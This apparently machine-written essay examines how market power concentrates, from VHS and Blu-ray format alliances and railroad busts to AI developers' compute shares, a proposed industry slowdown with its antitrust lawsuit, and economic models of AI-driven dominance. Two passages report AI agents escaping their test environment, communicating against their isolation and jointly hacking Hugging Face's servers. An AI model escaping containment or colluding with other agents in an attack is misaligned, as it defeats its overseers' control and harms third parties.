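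The larger alliance won, but it became larger because its leader, JVC, offered better terms. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC shared the technology so openly that it earned little from its victory. By Riker's reasoning, JVC should have stopped recruiting once it had enough partners to win, but that reasoning assumes a fixed prize, and each new partner made VHS more valuable to the rest.

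### Blu-ray and HD DVD

Sony's side won the next such contest. In 2006 two kinds of high-definition disc went on sale, Sony's Blu-ray and Toshiba's HD DVD. Toshiba had Microsoft, Intel and NEC as allies, and its players were cheaper. Sony had more of the Hollywood studios and most of the other large electronics makers, including Matsushita, Philips and Samsung. It also put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3, so millions of people who wanted a games console got a Blu-ray player with it.

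Toshiba won the studio Paramount's support in August 2007, but the contest stayed open while Warner, the largest seller of home video, released films in both formats. On 4 January 2008 Warner announced that it would drop HD DVD. Large retailers such as Walmart followed, and Toshiba abandoned the format on 19 February. The market had been split for almost two years, but it settled on one format in less than seven weeks once the studios and shops all expected the same winner. As with VHS, nobody can separate the effect of Sony's larger alliance from that of everything else Sony did, and the console may have mattered as much as the allies.

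### Who joins which alliance

In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, Robert Axelrod and colleagues (1995) tried to predict which firms would ally to support a standard. They assumed that a firm wants its alliance to be large, so that its standard wins, but dislikes being allied with rivals, especially close ones. They counted two general computer makers, or two specialists in engineering workstations, as close rivals. An arrangement is stable if no firm would gain by switching alliances on its own.

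They tested this on nine computer companies that in 1988 had to choose between two versions of the operating system Unix. AT&T and Sun led one camp, and IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard were in the other. The model produced two stable arrangements, one of which placed every firm correctly except IBM. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two random predictions would do this well up to 8% of the time. There are 256 ways to divide nine firms into two camps, and ten of them are within one firm of any given prediction. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small case.

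The model predicts which firms will ally with each other, but it does not predict which camp will win, and in this case neither did. The two camps ended their rivalry in 1993, when Microsoft was about to enter their market, and merged their organisations the following year. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes many markets with network effects in which incompatible products have survived together. VHS and Blu-ray are famous partly because they won so completely, so they are a poor guide to how often one side wins the whole market.

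### Superstar firms

Statistics on whole economies avoid this bias towards famous cases. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used the US Economic Census to measure the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms between 1982 and 2012. That share rose by about 14 percentage points in retail and about 6 points in manufacturing, and it also rose in the other four sectors they studied.

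Autor and colleagues call the leading firms "superstars". In their explanation, global competition and easier price comparison send customers to the most productive firm in each industry, so firms become large because they are more productive rather than the other way round. They accept that network effects and the fixed cost of software could have the same result. Leading firms have also become more specialised. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average, but by 2012 it was active in fewer than nine.

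Other economists, including Thomas Philippon, blame the rise in concentration on weaker enforcement of antitrust law, the law against monopolies and unfair competition. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were tougher, and that productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. They do not rule out weak enforcement as a cause in particular industries, such as healthcare.

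The trend began well before the 1980s, so recent policy alone is less likely to explain it. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found that the largest 1% of US corporations held 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in recent years. In a 2022 draft of the study, they linked rising concentration to spending on research and information technology, which they interpreted as a sign of growing economies of scale. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) report that the top 1% of firms in six rich countries made about 50% of sales in the 1950s and 80% in the 2010s, while their share of employees stayed at about half. Large firms have therefore grown much more in output than in employees, perhaps because they can best afford to automate.

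Sales can become more concentrated nationally while becoming less concentrated in each town. In a simple example, 100 towns each have one hardware shop, all of the same size. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the customers. The largest firm's share of national sales rises from 1% to 50%, but the largest firm's share in each town falls from 100% to 50%. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2019), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found this pattern in the United States between 1990 and 2014. When a leading firm opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years.

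Smith and Ocampo (2022) dispute this for retail. Using census records of what each shop sold, they found that local concentration rose almost as fast as national concentration between 1992 and 2012. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, defined markets by which products consumers treat as alternatives. They found that 42% of these markets were highly concentrated by the US government's definition, but that concentration had been falling since 1994. National concentration has clearly risen, but it is much less clear that customers have fewer sellers to choose from.

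None of these figures shows that the same firms stay on top. The top 1% of firms could have a growing share of sales even if a new company replaced the leader every ten years.

### Limits on large firms

Large companies can succeed, though Adam Smith thought they would be too wasteful and badly managed. They do still lose some work to problems of coordination, which the economist Oliver Williamson modelled in 1967 as a loss of control at each level of management. Suppose that every manager supervises ten people and that 10% of the useful work is lost at each level. A firm with 1,000 workers has three levels and keeps 73% of their useful work. A firm with a million workers has six levels and keeps 53%, so it has 1,000 times as many workers as the smaller firm but does only about 730 times as much useful work. A loss of this kind can easily cancel a modest economy of scale but not a large one.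 In one model of an economy run by AI, the loss disappears.

Firms that combine unrelated businesses have fewer economies of scale to offset the drawbacks of combining them. Hoffman reports that shareholders often decide such companies are worth less than their parts would be separately, and that the industrial group Honeywell is splitting into three.

Even a leader with a strong network effect can lose to a newcomer. Myspace, a social network that started in 2003, had over 100 million accounts by 2006, and its owner, News Corporation, had paid $580 million for the company behind it. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and spread from one university to the next. Students could reach far more people on Myspace, but most of the people they knew were soon on Facebook. Facebook was the larger network within each university, and it opened to everyone only after it had won over the students. It overtook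 Myspace worldwide in 2008, and News Corporation sold Myspace in 2011 for about $35 million. Myspace had the lead first, although the Santa Fe Institute gives Facebook's victory over it as an example of a firm that got ahead and locked in a market.

Antitrust law can also constrain large firms. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, partly in response to Standard Oil, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke the company into 34 parts. By then new oil fields in Texas had brought in rivals, and Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen from 90% to about 65%. As Ma and colleagues point out, antitrust law targets unfair conduct rather than size, so a firm that grows by being better faces little risk from it. Enforcement also varies in strictness. Goswami (2026), in *We're in the 'call me, maybe' era of M&A*, writes that US officials now allow mergers that were once unthinkable. The largest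 deal of 2025 was the $85 billion agreement to combine the railroads Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern.

### Did a crash make the big railroads bigger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The United States had three booms and busts in railroad building between 1869 and 1896. At the height of the biggest, in the early 1870s, spending reached nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). The investment firm Alhambra Partners says about a quarter of railroads went bankrupt after the crash of 1873, and about a quarter again after the crash of 1893.

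The first of these crashes only weakly supports Wheeler's argument. The financier Jay Gould did buy into weakened lines, taking control of Union Pacific in 1874 and of several others by 1881. But other investors soon started building again, and the network more than doubled in length between 1873 and 1890. Railroads that had survived the crash then faced new competitors and repeated price wars. One of Gould's systems, the Wabash, went bankrupt in 1884.

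The crash of 1893 fits the argument better. By 1906 seven groups of investors controlled about two thirds of the country's track. Yet many of the largest railroads were among the victims, including Union Pacific, Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe, which all went bankrupt in 1893 because they had borrowed heavily to expand. The transcontinental lines were central to the depressions of the period, according to an interview published by Derek Thompson. Those who still had money or credit gained. J. P. Morgan's bank reorganised one bankrupt line after another and kept a say in running them. James J. Hill's Great Northern, which had borrowed more cautiously, stayed solvent and joined Morgan in taking control of the larger Northern Pacific.

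The crash was also only one cause of the mergers. Most of them took place between about 1898 and 1904, after business had recovered and money was easy to raise. In 1897 the Supreme Court had ruled that railroads could not agree on prices with one another, which gave them a reason to merge instead. Many manufacturers merged between 1898 and 1904 without first going bankrupt. Regulators eventually acted against Hill and Morgan, and in 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of the company through which they held both northern lines.

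This evidence suggests that a crash moves property to whoever has cash left, which in the 1890s was often not the largest firm. AI may be different. Fortune notes that much of the investment has come from large technology companies' profits rather than the kind of borrowing that ruined the railroads, although investors have recently become less confident about this. Those companies also own parts of the AI developers they supply. Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that regulators should undo these holdings before a crash, so that one failure does not bring down the others. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also predicts that a bust would concentrate the industry, but suggests that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could outlast the firms that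 made them and remain available to newcomers.

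## AI developers: who has the compute and who leads

For an AI developer, size mostly means *compute*, the computing power it uses to develop and run its models. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Like a head count of soldiers, the unit doesn't capture some differences in quality, since chips with the same top speed can perform differently on the same task.

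Most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

A company that owns more compute than its rivals may not have more available for training models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but about half of that served its cloud business, and part of the rest ran services such as advertising. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, but Epoch AI considers them much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

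### How much each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five *frontier developers* (companies that train the most capable AI models) were using in December 2025. The last column of the table below gives each developer's best score by mid-August 2026 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale.

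| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 156.2 |

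OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same number, 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Yet 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's own power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, at $6.8 billion against $16.3 billion. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. It almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI, but how much less is unclear.

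The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put their combined share at probably under half, and OpenAI's at 10–15%.

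Those shares may rise. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the top two developers hold 20% of all compute and these growth rates continue, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the supply of chips, and investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Compute is also scarce enough that one developer's gain is partly another's loss. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

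### Did the largest user lead?

The developer with the most compute probably led for most of the past two years. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic one. OpenAI held the top score for all but about six weeks of those 21 months. A company that releases models often will set more records, but that can't explain why OpenAI stayed in first place for so long.

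Then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead by less than one point in June 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Latent Space describes as the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre project. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on many measures, including a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which it solved 97.6%.

The table gives only modest support to the idea that more compute means better models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank first and second in compute, but second and third in capability. Anthropic ranks third in compute and first in capability. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still agree at least this closely about 18% of the time, because there are only 120 ways to order five companies.

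All five developers are also very large. The largest uses less than three times as much compute as the smallest, so differences in size can have little effect, as in the study of reef fish in which few encounters involved a group. A comparison across a wider range of sizes should show a stronger effect, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside Epoch AI's top five for compute, scored 157.3 in July with its Kimi K3, slightly above the best score from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. However, Moonshot could learn from models that others had already built, so its score is weak evidence about what it takes to lead.

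### What a doubling of compute buys

Returns to compute diminish. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls as developers spend more compute on training it. If $C$ is the compute and $L$ the error, they found that $L$ is roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ when the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. A doubling therefore has the same proportional effect at any scale:

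$$\frac{L(2C)}{L(C)} = 2^{-0.05} \approx 0.966$$

Each doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.4%. Going from 8 units of compute to 16 therefore brings a similar improvement to going from 1 to 2, but takes eight more units instead of one. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute.

The index allows a rough estimate of how much each doubling of compute raises the best score. That score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Over much of that time, OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, or two doublings. If compute alone had caused the gain, each doubling would have added 7 points. The true figure is probably lower, because developers also found better training methods.

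At 7 points per doubling, OpenAI's 46% compute lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 would be worth just under 4 points, or a little over three months of progress. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a gap that small could easily be within measurement error. Better methods could also cancel it. At the same rate, a developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would trail by up to 23 points, or about 20 months, which would be much harder to make up.

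### How Anthropic caught up

Part of the answer may be that Anthropic used a larger share of its compute for research. OpenAI has around a billion users to serve, and in 2025 it split its compute about equally between running its products and developing new models. Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Applied to the December estimates, these shares would give OpenAI about 0.87 million H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 0.79 million. The comparison is rough because the shares come from different periods, but it suggests that the two companies were much closer in research compute than in total compute. Similarly, the smaller group of chimpanzees at Ngogo may have had more fighters where the attacks took place.

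Anthropic also had a product that people would pay a lot for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to cause a jump in demand. Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the index, 3 points below a Google model released six days earlier, so customers were evidently paying for something that a general score does not measure well.

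Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the portion it receives. Such sales made up roughly 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025. If that percentage still holds, excluding these sales entirely would lower Anthropic's annualized revenue to about $50 billion, still more than OpenAI's.

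Anthropic then spent the money on compute. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. The loop exists, but in this case it helped the smaller company catch up. As JVC did with its video format, Anthropic succeeded with customers before it became large.

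Anthropic was able to grow this fast because its rivals sell compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year. Google supplies it with chips, even though Google DeepMind competes with it. Owners who could earn more by renting out their chips than by training models on them have let a competitor get ahead, though they could also refuse to renew the contracts.

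Anthropic's caution about spending meant that it later paid more for some of its compute. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said that the company spent somewhat less than some of its rivals, and implied that others were reckless. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, predicted that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic, and in one sense it did. Anthropic normally books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices. Still, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that OpenAI's heavier spending had made investors less interested in buying its shares.

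### Imitation and falling prices

A leader in AI can't keep what it has learned to itself for long. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. That gap was slightly longer than in October 2025, so the followers were keeping pace but not catching up. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks in October 2026.

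Followers can learn directly from a stronger model by *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested this when it released its R1 model in January 2025, by training a much smaller model in two ways. The small model solved 47% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition after learning by trial and error on its own attempts, and 73% after learning from solutions that R1 had written. Distillation also needed far less computing power, but it works only if somebody has already built a stronger model. It therefore helps followers stay close more than it helps them overtake.

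Open-weight models accounted for over a third of the text that companies processed with AI in September 2026, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey of 200 companies that Bloomberg Opinion cites. The companies expected that share to reach 41% within another year. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems to save money.

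Developers with a large share of use can still have a small share of revenue. China's six leading AI companies, several of which make open-weight models, earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers will pay far more for the best model when the work is valuable enough.

Prices are falling even for leading models. Anthropic has said that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson argues that developers are trapped between rising compute costs and falling prices for what they sell. Anthropic's accounts don't show this yet. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, though it must also pay for the next generation of models.

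### Capital, chips and export rules

Lenders and investors have been willing to pay for that in advance. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in data centres, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue took off. The newsletter mtslive reports, without giving a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic received $217 billion of the $366 billion in venture capital that went to Californian companies in 2026, or nearly 60%. Few newcomers can raise money on this scale, but Anthropic's case suggests that lenders will back a promising challenger as well as the current leader.

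The same commitments could ruin a company whose growth slows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. About $70 billion is due within a year, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Revenue grew by almost half in that quarter, so that bill looks manageable. But the railroads that went bankrupt in 1893 had also borrowed to expand while their prospects looked good.

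Long contracts also favour large developers over small ones. A company that can commit to billions of dollars of compute a year ahead gets a lower price than one that must rent at short notice, and is more likely to get chips when they are scarce.

US export rules partly protect the American leaders from their Chinese rivals. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and most of the American chips that Chinese companies buy are weaker versions designed to stay within the limits. But Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad.

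### Four possible markets

How far the leaders can pull away depends partly on whether customers can replace one model with another. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, combines this with how much money it takes to build a competitive model, and gets four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Money needed to compete | Who gains most besides chip and compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
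| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Companies that build applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | A few very large producers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Little | Companies with data and expertise in one industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The leading developers and Big Tech |

Gahntz does not say which of the four scenarios is most likely, but argues that only Big AI would justify the leading developers' current valuations. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four.

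The evidence from 2026 fits the two expensive scenarios best. Anthropic's commitments alone show that competing at the top is expensive today. It is harder to judge whether models are interchangeable. Companies do a third of their AI work with open-weight models, which suggests that models are interchangeable for many tasks, but the much higher revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests this isn't true of the most valuable ones. Either way, even if no developer stays ahead for long, power could concentrate among the owners of compute, whose share has already risen by eight percentage points in less than two years.

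### A coalition of the leaders

In September 2026 the leading developers considered cooperating to slow down. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for outside experts to evaluate AI models. He warned that within six to 12 months an AI system might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

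Some worrying incidents had already happened. In one, unreleased AI models escaped their developer's test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The argument for acting together is that a developer that slows down alone would fall behind its rivals. Senior employees of several leading developers made this point in a public statement in July and called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. Suppose two developers each gain 6 if both slow down and 4 if both race, because racing makes a disaster more likely. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 8. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 4. A binding agreement to slow down would give them 6 each. Everyone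 benefits from this kind of safety without having to divide it, so in the models of group contests, adding members to the coalition should not reduce what each one gains.

But the same companies compete for customers, a prize they must divide, and each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell who is keeping to it. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so the company could double its research effort without leaving that range. Outside evaluators would need much better access to detect a violation.

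Developers outside the coalition could also catch up during a pause. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so the leaders could stop completely for about four months before others drew level. A longer pause would have to slow the followers too, by law or by limiting their access to chips. This is why the plan can look like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals, even if its supporters are sincere about safety. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

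The effect of a slowdown depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders slow down, smaller developers gain time to catch up. If everyone must pass the same expensive tests, the cost is hardest on small companies. A limit on everybody's progress would freeze the present ranking. In his essay, Amodei wrote openly of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The newspaper *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

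Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow progress and that this makes their subscriptions worth less. They object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

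The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that pointing to similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and four executives who publicly favour the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. If there was an agreement, its good purpose may not excuse it. An engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence in 1978, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress.

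Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A federal law could avoid the antitrust problem and bind every developer in the United States, including the small ones. But President Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a hoax, and no American law could make developers in China slow down.

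## Models of how AI could concentrate power

The leading AI developers are still close enough to overtake one another. Economists have recently modelled how more capable AI could end this, either by letting a firm grow without becoming harder to manage or by making a country's lead in output self-reinforcing. The AI in these models does not exist yet, so the models can show what would follow from their assumptions but not how likely that outcome is.

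### Firms with no best size

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind ask whether AI could remove the coordination losses that limit the size of firms. They distinguish *competence*, which is how well workers do tasks such as coding or writing, from *coordination*, which is how well they work together as their number grows.

In their example, a firm of $m$ workers with competence $L$ and average coordination $c$ has an output per worker of

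$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the net loss from having more colleagues to deal with. Output per worker peaks when the firm has

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

workers. Competence does not appear in this formula, so more competent workers raise output at every size but leave the best size unchanged. Better coordination increases the best size, slowly at first and then without limit:

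| Coordination ($c$) | Best size | Change in output per worker when a very large firm grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | −44% |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | −21% |
| 0.99 | 174 | −2% |
| 1 | No limit | None |
| 1.05 | No limit | +12% |

In the example, human coordination is 0.75 for most workers. Imas and colleagues give several reasons why AI might coordinate better. People forget things, know more than they can put into words, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model share the same knowledge, can hand over a complete record of their work, and can pursue the same objective.

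Competence alone would not give AI this advantage, and AI that is better than the average person may still lose to a team of people. In the example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Each has a competence of only 1.8 alone because their weaker skill holds them back, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both tasks would beat any individual coder or writer but lose to the team if it coordinated no better than the team did.

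A small improvement in coordination can then have a sudden effect. Imas and colleagues hold the AI's score at 4 for both tasks, below the human team's 5, and gradually raise its coordination from 0.80. When it reaches about 0.85, firms run entirely by AI become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

If coordination rises above 1, one giant AI firm supplies any market with enough demand. In a small market, it can't sell enough to benefit fully from its size, so some human firms survive. But the giant firm in this model has less power than its size suggests, and only breaks even, because anyone can rent any number of copies of the AI at the same price and compete with it. If compute were scarce, or its owners refused to rent it out, the largest firm could charge more and use the profits to stay ahead.

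Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents still coordinate badly. In one set of tests, teams of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information or checked their work poorly. In another, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on plans whose steps had to be carried out in order. Both studies date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents working for longer.

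The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to interpret. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. The attack is also evidence that hundreds of agents can act together without anyone organising them.

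Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and leave open whether AI will reach a coordination of 1. The example's formula was chosen for convenience, so its exact numbers matter less than the difference between coordination just below 1 and just above it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A whole economy could have increasing returns too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, notes that countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more of them, they would produce more output, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger.

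In the simplest version, doubling an economy doubles its growth rate, so the yearly increase in output $Y$ is proportional to the square of output:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the starting output and $k$ sets the pace. Output becomes unbounded at the time $1/(kY_0)$, which comes sooner for a larger economy. If one country starts with 60 units and the rest of the world with 40, they grow as follows:

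| Time passed, as a share of the time until the leader's output is unbounded | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 100% | Unbounded | 120 | Nearly all |

Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite when the other side's has only tripled. Real output can't be infinite, so the formula must stop applying once limits on energy, materials or technology slow growth. The outcome depends on whether the leader gets far enough ahead before then.

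How far a leader can outgrow the rest of the world depends heavily on how much growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. If doubling an economy raised its growth rate by 41% instead of 100%, the rest of the world would grow about 30-fold before the leader's output became unbounded. If the growth rate rose by only 7%, the rest of the world would grow about 100 trillion-fold first, and physical limits would stop both sides long before then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

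### Why the leader needs more than half

The leader must start with more than half of world output because other countries can trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, and everyone had the same AI, the rest of the world could grow as a single trading bloc and outgrow it. As in Lanchester's battles, smaller sides that would lose separately can win if they combine.

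The leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output anyway. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose as much, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a bloc.

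But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the damage might be unequal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's only halved, from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. Forethought thinks the leader would more likely reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

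Diffusion is a stronger objection, and the one that leaves Forethought most uncertain. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. An American AI company would also have good reason to sell its services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

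Copying may not keep pace with faster growth, though. A country four months behind the leader produces less than 1% less if the leader's output doubles every 30 years, but only one sixteenth as much if it doubles every month. Followers could shorten the delay if they had AI nearly as good as the leader's, but that assumes the leader has only a small lead in AI.

A bloc that outgrew the rest might also split. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join, as the actors in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model do. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its country from breaking away.

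Forethought deliberately leaves military force out of the model. A country that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might attack while it still could, and nuclear weapons could let it resist demands from a much richer rival. The policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear weapons would still allow this even if AI let a country destroy 95% of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. An enemy with 200 warheads would have ten left. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could let a country disarm its rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Nobody can safely test either view, but the leading country would have to be very confident in its weapons to rely on Pimpale's.

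Even an enormous economic lead could be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader might make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether that would work, because other countries would have good reason to claim their own share and to object if the leader took more.

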